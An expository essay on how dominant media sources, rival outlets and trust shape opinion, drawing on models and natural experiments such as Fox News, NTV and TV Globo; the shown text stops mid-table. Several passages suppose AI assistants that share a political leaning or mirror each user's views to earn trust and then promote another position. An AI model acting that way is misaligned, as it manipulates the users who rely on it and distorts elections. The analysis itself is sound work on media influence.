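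The same pattern would appear if agents were averaging their opinions with a dominant source, namely the model's built-in position. A simulation meant to test whether an outside source can capture a population may therefore contain a dominant source before the researcher adds one.

When agents run on different language models, the stronger models can have more influence on what the group agrees on. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents settle on one of three meaningless five-letter labels. A large, a medium and a small model each ran a third of the agents, and each agent's memory started out filled with its own model's label. At each step, one agent named a label and another added it to its memory. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families tested. With only two models, the larger one won between 67 and 83 per cent of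 runs in the four families tested. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of runs, fairly close to an even split.

Small differences in influence had large effects. The researchers estimated how strongly each model favoured whichever label was most common in its memory. In Google's Gemma 4 family, this tendency was only 8 per cent stronger in the largest model than in the medium one, yet the largest model's label won 78 per cent of runs. Since the labels meant nothing, this is evidence about conventions among AI agents, not about persuasion on matters people care about.

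The choice of language model can also change the result of a simulated debate. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found different patterns of opinion change when they ran two models on the same networks. They note that language models are known to agree too readily, avoid intense conflict, exaggerate people's preference for others like themselves and lean towards the scientific consensus. Their simulation can't establish whether agents recoil, because whenever an agent rejected an argument, the program automatically moved its opinion one step away.

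Language-model agents are more useful for predicting other language-model agents. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model whether it would share a political post, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of circumstances. The model almost never shared the post when two of its ten contacts had. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post. The researchers could use these measurements to predict how far posts spread through networks of 1,000 such agents. They note that people's responses usually can't be measured this way, because a person can't answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering it.

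## Do rival sources protect an audience?

Few people hear only one source. A rival can stop a dominant source from capturing an audience completely, but only if it sends a different message to the same people. Rivals with separate audiences can divide a population, and rivals with the same message have the same effect as one larger source.

### Two sources that everyone hears

Take the averaging rule without anchoring and add a second source. The sources are at m₁ and m₂ with weights λ₁ and λ₂, and each agent's contacts share the remaining weight. By the same reasoning as for one source, everyone ends up at

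(λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

A source at 1 with a weight of 0.08 and a rival at 0 with a weight of 0.02 therefore leave everyone at 0.8. Without the rival, everyone would end up at 1, so the rival prevents total capture, but opinions still end up much closer to the stronger source. Halving both weights would slow the process without changing the result. The agents' initial opinions don't affect the result either, so the two sources together still capture a population that would have agreed on 0.3 by itself and move it to 0.8.

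Anchoring can protect people more than a weak rival does. If α = 0.1 and the initial mean is 0.3, the stronger source alone moves the mean to 0.61, compared with 1 without anchoring. Adding the rival lowers the mean only to 0.55.

When people copy each other's opinions, the average opinion is the same, as it was with two opposed groups of zealots. Bhat and Redner (2019) added two opposed news sources to the voter model in *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources* and worked out how far the population strays from that average.

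Whether rival sources protect an audience depends on how much influence each source has compared with one ordinary voter. When two equal sources reach everyone and each has less influence on a voter than one other person has, the population spends most of its time near unanimity, on one side or the other. If each has more, which is easy for a mass medium, the split is usually near 50–50. In a population of 1,000, source weights of 0.08 and 0.02 amount to the influence of about 89 and 22 people, and the majority typically stays within about four percentage points of 80 per cent.

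Unanimity also takes a very long time to reach. In *Opinion Formation under Antagonistic Influences* (2019), Bhat and Redner show that the weaker source determines how this time grows with the population. If that source has the influence of two people, a population ten times as large takes about 100 times as long to reach unanimity.

### Separate audiences

Now suppose half of the agents follow only a source at 0 and the other half only a source at 1, each with a weight of λ = 0.1. The population's mean is 0.5 whatever happens, but the distance between the two audiences depends on how much they talk to each other. If s is the share of an agent's conversation that takes place within its own audience, the audiences settle at a distance of

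λ / (1 − (1 − λ)(2s − 1))

| Conversation within one's own audience (s) | Where the two audiences settle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.32 and 0.68 |
| 100% | 0 and 1 |

In the last row, each source has completely captured its own audience. If everyone started near 0.5, competition has polarized a population that would have agreed without any sources. Bhat and Redner found the same pattern when they divided voters into two groups with few links between them and gave each group its own source. The groups held opposite opinions most of the time, and did so more often when the sources were stronger or there were fewer links.

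Opposed media can also bring people closer together if people rarely hear from them. *A noisy opinion formation model with two opposing mass media* (Takesue, 2020) simulated 1,000 agents who moved slightly towards each opinion they heard, with a random error each time. Each agent followed one of two outlets for the whole run. When one update in 1,000 came from an outlet, opinions were less spread out than without media, even if the outlets were near the extremes of the opinion range. When half of the updates came from outlets, the distribution of opinions had two peaks.

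Takesue argues that rare contact with outlets narrows the spread of opinion because an outlet indirectly connects everyone who follows it, much as a few extra links in the network would. Frequent contact outweighs conversation between the audiences, so each moves towards its own outlet. The narrowing also depends on the random errors, which make opinions drift apart when there are no media. If the population would otherwise have reached full agreement, the outlets would have no spread to reduce.

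### Who captures whom?

Sources that depend on an audience may adjust their message to please it. Suppose a source moves a share k of the way towards its audience's mean opinion at each step, while the audience gives the source a weight of λ and has no anchoring. The two meet, and the audience has then covered a fraction

λ / (λ + k)

of the original distance. With λ = 0.02 and k = 0.1, an audience at 0.3 and a source at 0.9 meet at 0.4. The source has moved five times as far as the audience, so it is more accurate to say that the audience captured the source. With k = 0.002, they meet at about 0.85 and the source has captured the audience.

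A source that always matches its audience's mean opinion does not change that mean and only speeds up agreement. But a source that follows only some listeners, such as paying subscribers, pulls the rest of the audience toward those listeners' opinions.

A source can also adopt its audience's views on most subjects to change the audience's view on one. Pinto, Balenzuela and Dorso (2015), in *Setting the Agenda*, added such an outlet to Axelrod's model, with 2,500 agents and ten cultural features. The outlet kept one trait fixed, which represented the view it promoted, and could change the other nine. Its followers were the agents who shared the fixed trait.

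The table shows the results with 60 possible traits per feature, when one interaction in 100 was with the outlet.

| How the outlet chose its other nine traits | Agents who adopted the fixed trait |
|---|---|
| It never changed them | Just under 25% |
| It copied the commonest traits among its followers | Just over 25% |
| It copied the commonest traits among everyone else | 100% |

Fixed messages do badly at these settings because about 85 per cent of agents start with nothing in common with them. An outlet that imitates the agents it has not yet reached gains traits in common with them. It won everyone over at every setting that Pinto and colleagues tried, even when it changed only one trait at a time. An observer who looked only at the nine adaptable traits would see the outlet following its audience, and would miss that the audience was adopting the outlet's position on the tenth.

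The outlet took about as long to win over the last quarter of the agents as it took to win over the first three quarters. While pursuing that last quarter, it constantly changed its traits to suit a few scattered holdouts and had little in common with its existing followers. Agents in the model cannot cancel their subscriptions, although real readers might at that point.

### When rivals compete for an audience

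Two competing outlets that both adjust their positions to public opinion can drive it to an extreme. In the main version of the model by Out and colleagues, each user follows one of two outlets, which place themselves a fixed percentage above and below the population's current mean opinion. Once opinions settle, a new period begins, in which users' latest opinions become their initial ones and the outlets reposition themselves around the new mean.

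Suppose the mean starts at 0.5, the outlets stay 20 per cent above and below it, and 60 per cent of users follow the upper one. With nine friends per user and a source weight of 2 per cent, as in the earlier example, the mean rises only to 0.503 in the first period. After about 77 periods, it is 0.83 and the upper outlet has reached 1. If the outlets had stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the mean would never have passed 0.52. The mean drifts upward because the larger outlet stays a little ahead of the public, like the campaigner who leads voters in steps.

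Out and colleagues found in simulations that a lead of one user was enough to radicalize populations of about 4,000 and 7,000 in which everyone had the same number of friends. At the settings above, however, a lead of one user would take about 62,000 periods to radicalize a population of 4,039, with each period long enough for opinions to settle. When audiences were exactly equal, the mean opinion in these networks did not move. In real networks from Facebook and Wikipedia, it drifted to one end or the other even with equal audiences, probably because one outlet happened to have the better-connected users.

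Outlets may also respond to one another. *Influence of media on collective debates* (Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala, 2013) simulated 10,000 people with bounded confidence and outlets that tracked which competitor had the most followers. When every outlet moved towards the most followed one, people reached consensus once ε was about 0.5, the same level as without media. Below that level, the outlets made the change from several opinions to a single opinion more gradual, and this effect was stronger with a few outlets than with many.

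The result changed when half of the links between outlets were hostile, so that an outlet moved away from a successful opponent. The population then never reached full consensus, even when everyone was open to every opinion. The average number of opinion groups stayed steady while their positions kept shifting. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare this to endless public arguments like the one over vaccines and autism. The hostile outlets keep the disagreement going because they move away from whatever the leader's message is, rather than holding a fixed position.

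In a 2005 model of the news market by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, competition lowers the price of news but can increase its slant, because readers like to have their beliefs confirmed. If readers disagree with one another, outlets have a reason to move apart. Two newspapers that both take a middle position have to compete on price, whereas papers with opposite slants can each charge more to their own side. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, cites this as an example of bias that comes from readers' demand and requires no political motive from the owner. New competitors would not remove that kind of bias, although a reader of both papers could compare them.

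### How many votes could an owner swing?

Prat calculates the largest effect a media owner could have on an election, given which sources people follow, without having to choose one influence rule. The calculation is based on each source's attention share, which is the fraction of a voter's attention it receives, averaged over all voters. A voter who follows four sources gives each a quarter of their attention.

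Prat's Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020) gives an example with 20 million citizens. Two television channels reach 10 million people each, so their ratings would be equal. The first channel's viewers have no other source, so its attention share is 50 per cent. The second channel's viewers follow two or four sources each, so its share is only 18.75 per cent.

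In the simplest version of the calculation, each voter remembers one news item. An owner with attention share A makes all of its items favour one candidate, while other outlets report honestly. If the opponent would win a share q of the vote under honest reporting, the owner's candidate now gets

A + (1 − A)(1 − q)

This equals one half when q = 1/(2(1 − A)), so the largest winning margin that the owner can overturn is

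2q − 1 = A / (1 − A)

With A = 0.25, the owner could defeat an opponent who would otherwise have won by two thirds to one third.

Prat applied this to American survey data from 2012. News Corp, which owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a margin of 22 percentage points, enough to change the result of almost every presidential election. That margin corresponds to an attention share of about 18 per cent. Comcast could have overturned a margin of 15 points, and Time Warner a margin of 12.

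These figures are upper bounds, which assume that voters don't correct for bias or leave a biased source, and that the owner cares only about winning. Some assumptions about voters' memory give even higher bounds. When Prat instead used measured effects of American media, which implied that 91 per cent of voters were immune, News Corp had a 9 per cent chance of swinging a presidential election.

Prat leaves opposed owners out of the calculation because they can only reduce the damage, and suggests treating like-minded owners as one. By the same arithmetic, an owner with an 18 per cent share can overturn 22 points alone. If a rival with a 10 per cent share slants all its news the other way, the figure falls to 11 points. If the second owner instead backs the same candidate, the two can overturn 39 points.

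### Platforms and AI assistants

Kennedy and Prat (2019) calculated attention shares from surveys in 36 countries. In every country, at least one media organization had a share of 8 per cent or more, according to Columbia Business School. If a quarter of voters naively follow whatever source they hear, an organization with an 8 per cent share controls 2 per cent of the vote. In a close race, about half of those people would have voted for the candidate it supports anyway, so 1 per cent of voters change sides and the margin moves by two percentage points.

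Facebook was among the three largest sources in the United States and 12 other countries in the 2017 data. But its attention share is hard to interpret, because users, their contacts and the ranking algorithm all help select the news that appears there. That share shows how much influence Facebook could have if it completely controlled the selection.

British regulators used attention shares when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017. Sky had about 6 per cent of attention to news in Britain, and Murdoch's News Corp had about 3 per cent. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds, but the British competition authority found that it might harm media plurality and recommended allowing it only if Fox sold Sky News. The companies never completed the deal.

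The same calculation could apply to AI assistants. Suppose three assistants each have an attention share of 8 per cent. Each could overturn a margin of about 9 points on its own, but if all three favoured the same candidate, they could overturn 32. This could happen without the companies coordinating, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leanings across families of language models. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every item favours one side. A mild shared leaning would have far less effect, but having three providers would do little to offset it.

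### Hidden facts

Rival sources protect an audience best when someone is trying to hide a fact, because a single outlet that publishes it may be enough to expose it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes a model in which a politician wants to suppress a damaging story. The politician has to compensate every outlet for the readers and prestige it would have gained by publishing, so the total compensation rises with the number of independent owners.

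The essay also reports that national leaders stay in office for about five years on average in countries where the five largest newspapers have less than 75 per cent of the audience, and for more than ten years where those newspapers have a larger share. This fits the model, but long-serving leaders may have helped to concentrate the press.

People may not see a fact even after it is published. In the 36-country data, older people, women, low earners and people without a college education tended to follow fewer sources. A country can therefore have many independent outlets while some of its citizens depend on only one.

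## Does distrust limit a dominant source?

People who use only one source may still notice when it misleads them and stop believing it. Most models exclude this possibility because they fix the source weight λ in advance. If λ instead depends on trust, distrust can limit a source's influence, most effectively when people can find out that the source was wrong.

### Keeping score

The Beta reputation rule is a simple model of listeners who check. Each listener counts the source's correct claims (hits) and false claims (misses), and trusts the source to the degree

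trust = (hits + 1) / (hits + misses + 2)

A listener with no experience of the source starts with trust of one half. After 18 hits and 2 misses, trust is 19/22, or 0.86. If every claim the listener checks after that is false, trust drops below one half after 17 checks. With 180 hits and 20 misses, it takes 161 checks to drop below one half, so a long record of accuracy protects a source that starts to lie. Listeners can reduce this protection by giving old evidence less weight. If each new check shrinks the earlier counts by 10 per cent, trust in a source that has long been right 90 per cent of the time drops below one half after six consecutive false claims.

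The source loses any listeners who leave at that point. Suppose instead that they stay and set λ to a tenth of their trust. In the first example, trust then falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow to prevent full agreement, as in Hegselmann and Krause's pair where one agent gradually stops listening to the other. Without anchoring, a source whose every checked claim is false would still pull the population half of the way to its position in about nine steps and 99 per cent of the way in about 210. Gradual distrust is effective only with anchoring, in which case opinions eventually return to where they started.

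Distrust also depends on listeners being able to check claims. If they can check only one claim in 100, it takes about 600 false claims for them to catch six. A broadcaster can report football scores and the weather accurately and slant only the stories that nobody can verify. An AI assistant could gain unearned trust in a similar way, without anyone intending it, if users judge its answers about politics by how well the code it writes runs. Listeners could keep a separate count for each subject, but their trust on subjects they can never check would stay at one half.

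### When people cannot check

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued in 2006 that readers who rarely learn the truth judge a news outlet by how well its reports fit what they already believe. This gives outlets a reason to slant their reports towards those beliefs.

Judging an outlet this way can be rational. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that a policy works, and thinks an unfamiliar outlet is equally likely to be reliable, meaning always right, or worthless, meaning right half the time. If the outlet reports that the policy works, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If it reports that the policy fails, the probability drops to 29 per cent. Later seeing the policy fail would raise that figure to 67 per cent, but a reader who never learns the outcome will continue to distrust the outlet even if its report was right.

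Many people probably go further than this. In the same example, the report that the policy fails should lower the reader's confidence in the policy from 80 to 57 per cent. A reader who first lowers their trust in the outlet to 29 per cent, and then uses that figure to weigh the same report, lowers their confidence in the policy only to 69 per cent. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake "pre-screening". The reader uses the report twice, first to judge the outlet and then, with that reduced trust, to judge the policy. Hsiaw and Cheng predict that first impressions of an expert's credibility have lasting effects and that too little trust is hard to correct.

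Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, work out what happens over many reports when people never learn the truth about any of them. People in this model compare each source with their own reasoning, which is noisy and may lean slightly to the left or right. Their only mistake is to be certain that it doesn't lean. If they know how accurate their reasoning is, their trust in a source eventually becomes

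trust = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) / person's accuracy

Accuracy here is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with the conservative position on each issue, so a left-wing bias is negative. The table compares an unbiased person with one who leans slightly right, with a bias of 0.10. Both have an accuracy of 0.15.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Trust from the unbiased person | Trust from the right-leaning person |
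|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right-wing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Left-wing | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The right-leaning person trusts the right-wing source more than the neutral one, although the neutral one is much more accurate. Such a small bias matters because the person's reasoning is so noisy that even a perfectly accurate source would have a correlation of only 0.15 with it. The right-wing source's correlation is nearly as high, at 0.12. Gentzkow and colleagues show that seeing more sources doesn't necessarily help, because people who see every source can disagree at least as much as people who each choose one.

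This kind of distrust limits a dominant source that sends everyone the same slanted message, because people who lean the other way learn to ignore it. It does not protect against a source that adapts to each person. A personalised feed or AI assistant that leaned right for right-leaning users and left for left-leaning ones would earn a trust of 0.8 from both groups. It could then use that trust to promote a view on another subject, much as the outlet in Pinto and colleagues' model copied its audience's traits to spread one of its own.

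People may also judge sources against something other than their own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues mention the Bible, what people's mothers say, and a news source in which people have extraordinary faith from the start. If that news source is the dominant one, its listeners will distrust any rival that contradicts it, so distrust protects the dominant source.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a source by its politics. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 75 per cent of conservative Republicans trusted Fox News and 77 per cent of liberal Democrats distrusted it. UC Irvine describes experiments with more than 2,400 participants, in which an expert's credentials mattered less once people knew the expert's politics. Both results fit the model, but they would also fit if people were simply loyal to their own side and never compared reports.

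### Two stable levels of trust

If trust in a source and agreement with it reinforce each other, the same source can end up with a lot of influence or very little. The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from a published model.

Suppose everyone has anchoring of α = 0.1 and the source is a distance of 1 from their initial opinions. They give it a weight of λ = 0.3 while their current opinions are less than 0.5 away from it, and λ = 0.02 otherwise. As in the earlier formula for a single source, opinions settle at a distance of α/(α + λ) from the source.

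- If people trust the source, the remaining distance is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This is less than 0.5, so they continue to trust it.
- If they distrust it, the remaining distance is 0.1/0.12 = 0.83. This is more than 0.5, so they continue to distrust it.

People who start from their initial opinions settle at a distance of 0.83 from the source, but a brief increase in the weight they give it can overcome their distrust. If something leads them to give it a weight of 0.3 for two steps, the distance falls to 0.60 and then 0.46. They then trust the source without further inducement and settle at 0.25. A scandal can have the opposite effect. If it cuts the weight to 0.02 for four steps, the distance grows from 0.25 to only 0.48 and trust recovers, but a fifth step takes it to 0.53 and the source loses its audience permanently. The model therefore shows hysteresis without the conformity that produces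 it in the Ising model.

The source could also gain trust by leading people in steps, like the campaigner among the eleven voters. If it first stands 0.45 from their initial opinions, then 0.80 and finally 1, and lets opinions settle each time, it never loses their trust.

The two outcomes depend on trust falling abruptly with distance. If the weight instead falls linearly from 0.3 at distance 0 to 0.02 at distance 1, opinions settle at 0.32 from any starting point in that range. The illustration also assumes that distrust only reduces the source's weight, but in the "negative publicity" case people reject whatever a distrusted source promotes.

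### Uncensored internet access in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave Chinese students a temporary push of this kind, towards a foreign rival of the censored domestic media. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get around the state's internet blocks. They then randomly assigned the others to four groups:

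| | No free access | Free access for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 185 | 313 |
| Encouragement for four months | 328 | 650 |

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced blocked foreign news sites and pointed out how differently they covered sensitive events. For another two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The researchers recorded which foreign websites the students with access visited, and surveyed all the groups at the start, after six months and after 18 months.

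Access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs. Even among regular users of the tool, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters did little to increase reading either, but the quizzes increased it. Students who had activated the tool went from almost no time on the *New York Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading for the remaining year of the experiment after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when the domestic media left out more stories. At the end, about 23 per cent of the students with access and encouragement paid to keep the tool, while fewer than 1 per cent of those without free access bought it.

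Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look." His results suggest that this may not be enough, because the newsletters showed students where to look, and most began reading only when they were paid to.

More than 99 per cent of the students knew about the censorship at the start, so ignorance of it can't explain the low demand. About 69 per cent did not completely trust the central government, but the students saw little extra value in foreign news until they had read some. Distrust may therefore do little to limit a dominant source if people don't expect its rivals to be worth the effort.

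The students who had both access and encouragement came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. Their beliefs also differed from those of the other students in the final survey:

- They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points less than the others expected.
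- About 35 per cent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

Some of the new beliefs were less accurate. The students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, while the others predicted about 3,364. It ended at 3,307. Trusting a new source doesn't always bring people closer to the truth, although a single year of share prices is a poor test of judgement.

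The change lasted after a temporary push, as the two-outcome illustration would predict, but Chen and Yang can't rule out other explanations. Students may have formed a habit, or the main obstacle may have been the effort of visiting an unfamiliar site for the first time. The encouragement alone is an unlikely cause, since students who received it without access hardly differed from those who received nothing.

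The changes were larger among students who had started with more favourable views of China's government and economy, although foreign coverage must have contradicted those students most. This counts against the idea that people trust only sources that agree with them. Chen and Yang advise caution about this result because they compared many subgroups, and these students also had more room to become critical.

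The students' new knowledge did not spread far. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a censored event correctly if a roommate actively read foreign news and knew about the event. In Chen and Yang's simulations, censorship survives even if many more students get free access, because few of them use it to read the news. If every student received both free access and the encouragement, sensitive news would reach the entire student population. The simulations assume that the government would not tighten its controls in response, and they concern students at selective universities, who may be easier or harder to influence than other citizens.

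## How far have dominant broadcasters moved people?

A broadcaster sometimes reaches one town but not the next for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the date of a cable company's contract. Economists treat these accidents as natural experiments and compare how the towns vote. They have measured changes in vote share ranging from less than one percentage point to about nine, with larger changes tending to occur where people have few other sources.

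### The persuasion rate

A change in vote share depends partly on how many people saw the message and how many of them already agreed with it. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it:

f = (y₁ − y₀) / ((e₁ − e₀)(1 − y₀))

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of people who vote in line with the message in places with and without access to it, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares who see it in those places.

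The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, apply a formula of this kind to a field experiment from 2005. Alan Gerber and two co-authors gave randomly chosen people in a Virginia county free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* before an election for governor. Afterwards, 36.3 per cent of this group said they had voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.1 per cent of people without a subscription. If 94 per cent of the group read the paper, the persuasion rate is

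0.072 / (0.94 × 0.709) = 0.11

The newspaper therefore persuaded about 11 per cent of the readers who would not have voted Democratic anyway. But a third group, which received the more conservative *Washington Times*, also voted more Democratic, though that difference could be due to chance. Gerber and his co-authors suggest that both papers reported scandals that were hurting the Republicans. Single-source models assume that people move towards the source's position, but these readers may have responded to news that both papers carried.

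### Fox News on American cable

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable companies had little room for new channels and signed contracts with Fox at different times, so the channel often reached one town years before its neighbours. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in similar towns without it. There was no such difference between 1992 and 1996, when the election came only a month after the launch.

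Vote shares leave out people who stay at home, so the persuasion rate needs an adjustment for turnout. In a town of 100,000 adults, access to the channel on cable added about 12,700 viewers, of whom about 9,500 would otherwise have voted Democratic or not at all. Comparing towns in the same congressional district gives an estimated rise of 0.42 points in the Republican vote share. The channel would have to persuade 320 of the 9,500 to vote Republican to produce that rise, which implies a persuasion rate of 3.4 per cent. Comparing towns in the same county gives a rate of 8.3 per cent.

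Both rates count everyone who would recall watching the channel in the past week. If only people who watched for at least one full half-hour count as viewers, the rates rise to 12 and 28 per cent, because the same change in votes comes from fewer than a third as many people.

Some of the effect came from getting people to vote. Turnout rose where Fox News arrived, especially in Democratic districts, and DellaVigna and Kaplan think that many of the new voters were already conservative. In an opinion model, the opinions of such people would not have changed. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel hardly covered, so its influence extended beyond the presidential candidates.

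Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found a serious error in the data on which towns had Fox News. Nearly 40 per cent of the places in the comparison group could watch it on cable. With better data, the effect on the vote falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points. It is less clear how the correction changes the persuasion rates, because the audience estimates used the same faulty data.

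Martin and Yurukoglu also relied on chance, but used Fox News's channel number on the local cable system. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the number often depended on which positions were free when the channel joined. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the viewers affected. The 2.5 minutes is an average, and could come from one person in 24 watching an extra hour.

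Fox News's cable channel number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996. It also did not predict how much time local satellite subscribers, whose channel numbers were the same nationwide, spent watching Fox News. This makes it unlikely that cable companies gave the channel better positions in conservative areas.

To estimate Fox News's total effect, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views and then move towards the views of the channels they watch. Removing Fox News from cable in this model lowers the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to a larger audience and a more conservative channel. The later figures are less certain because almost every cable system carried Fox News by then, leaving few places for comparison. Martin and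 Yurukoglu also extrapolate from a few extra minutes of viewing to the channel's whole audience.

### Where people had few other sources

The largest effect comes from Russia. Before the 1999 parliamentary election, the private channel NTV campaigned against Unity, the party that supported Vladimir Putin. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2009), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without NTV's signal. Where people could watch NTV, Unity's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the combined vote for opposition parties was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The effect on individual viewers remained after the researchers controlled for people's voting intentions a month earlier. It was smaller among people who knew more about politics or used other news sources.

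Silvio Berlusconi controlled most of Italy's television channels, including those of his company Mediaset, while he led one side of the country's politics. *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 study by Barone and co-authors on the arrival of independent digital channels. The effect on votes for Berlusconi was about as large as NTV's effect in Russia.

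NTV and the Italian digital channels each competed with a dominant source, so these results measure how much a new competitor can reduce that source's influence. They are indirect evidence that the dominant source influenced people in the first place. If viewers had already ignored or fully corrected for the slant of Berlusconi's channels, access to other channels should have made little difference to their votes.

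A more direct case is Brazil's presidential election of 1989, the country's first since 1960. Almost half of voters preferred no particular party. TV Globo reached 92 per cent of municipalities and was the only broadcaster in nearly a quarter of the country. Three days before the final round, the left-wing candidate, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, debated Fernando Collor live on all the main networks. The next evening, only Globo showed six minutes of highlights, which gave Collor 72 seconds more than Lula and concentrated on Lula's mistakes. Globo later acknowledged that an editor had ordered that the highlights show Collor's best moments and Lula's worst.

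*Edited Democracy* (Cavgias, Corbi and colleagues, 2019) compares places with and without Globo, because everyone with television could see the debate but only Globo's viewers could see the highlights. Between the two rounds of voting, Lula lost at least 1.9 percentage points in municipalities that received Globo, relative to those that did not. The rounds were 32 days apart, so this difference could include the effects of Globo's other programmes. A second comparison used opinion polls taken near state capitals over five days around the debate. People who could receive Globo were 8.6 percentage points less likely to support Lula than those who could not, and less likely by about the same amount to think he had won the debate.

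Collor won by 53 per cent to 47. Without the highlights, he would probably still have won if the lower estimate is right, but he would have lost if the higher one is right and held nationwide. *Media manipulation in young democracies*, the version of the study published in 2024, concludes that such manipulation is most powerful where media ownership is concentrated and inexperienced voters have few other sources.

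Comparing vote shares between countries exaggerates how much it matters that viewers have few alternatives. NTV probably reached a much larger share of Russian voters in 1999 than the share of American voters Fox News gained through cable in 2000. Unity was also only a few months old, so few voters can have had a settled loyalty to it. Comparisons within one country are more convincing, and in the United States, Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels.

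Martin and Yurukoglu simulated how much concentrated ownership might add to a broadcaster's influence. In their simulation, Fox News could have moved the 2008 vote share by 16 points by switching from the slant that most helped Democrats to the one that most helped Republicans. A single owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC could have moved it by 29 points. These figures assume that the owner cares only about votes and that the other channels do not respond.

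### Audiences that respond in opposite ways

The same broadcast can raise support for its message in one group and lower it in another. According to Enikolopov, Rochlitz and their co-authors, a 2015 study by Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic radio propaganda in Nazi Germany was effective where antisemitism had long been common but reduced support for its message where antisemitism had been rare. Biased assimilation can produce this drop in support because people interpret the message in favour of what they already believe, whereas averaging cannot because it never moves people away from a source.

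Radio's part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is harder to describe as a change in opinion. Riddle's *Informational policy* describes research that found significantly more violence against Tutsi people in areas that received Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines. The broadcasts may have increased hatred. They may also have convinced people who already hated Tutsi that others would join the attacks or that nobody would punish them. In that case, a threshold model would describe the effect better than a source weight, because people's actions would have changed more than their opinions.

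Two field experiments in Russia in 2016 tested the effects of an independent TV channel under a more established autocracy. Cable companies had dropped TV Rain two years earlier under government pressure, and about 40,000 people paid to watch it online. Shortly before the parliamentary election, Enikolopov and colleagues offered everyone in 15 cities a free month of TV Rain and advertised the offer on the social network VKontakte. On average, the offer had no clear effect on the vote for the ruling party, United Russia. But it raised the party's vote in districts where the party had already been strong and lowered it where the party had been weak.

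In the second experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,211 internet users by telephone and gave two thirds of them free access. The results depended on where people got their news.

| Main news sources | Effect of the offer on voting for United Russia |
|---|---|
| Social media among them | About a third more likely among people who had planned to vote for it, with little change among others |
| Traditional media only | 25 percentage points less likely, whatever people had planned |

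The researchers suggest that social media gave the party's supporters counterarguments and a place to discuss them with like-minded people. If so, a source's effect depends on the conversations around it as well as its message.

However, the effects are too large for the amount of viewing to explain. In the cities, page views on TV Rain's site rose by about 11 per cent, but only about 1.1 per cent of residents visited the site on a typical day. If visits rose in proportion, the campaign added roughly one daily visitor for every 800 residents. Yet in a district where 25 per cent of registered voters had backed United Russia in 2011, the fitted gain is almost eight votes per 100 registered voters. In the survey, the offer led only about 14 per cent of people to start watching, which cannot by itself explain a fall of 25 points.

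People may have reacted to the advertisements or to the offer itself, as the researchers acknowledge for the city experiment. Chance may also have inflated the results, since there were only 15 treated cities and 483 people who answered the survey after the election. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an independent channel can provoke opposite reactions than of how strong those reactions are.

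### From votes to source weight

In the anchored averaging model, a source moves people a fraction λ/(α + λ) of the way to its own position. If that fraction is 8 per cent, then

λ/α = 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 0.09

so people give their initial opinions more than eleven times as much weight as they give the source. The table applies the same conversion to several persuasion rates, as if each were the fraction of the distance that people moved.

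| Message | Persuasion rate | Implied λ/α |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News in 2000, anyone who recalled watching | 3–8% | 0.04–0.09 |
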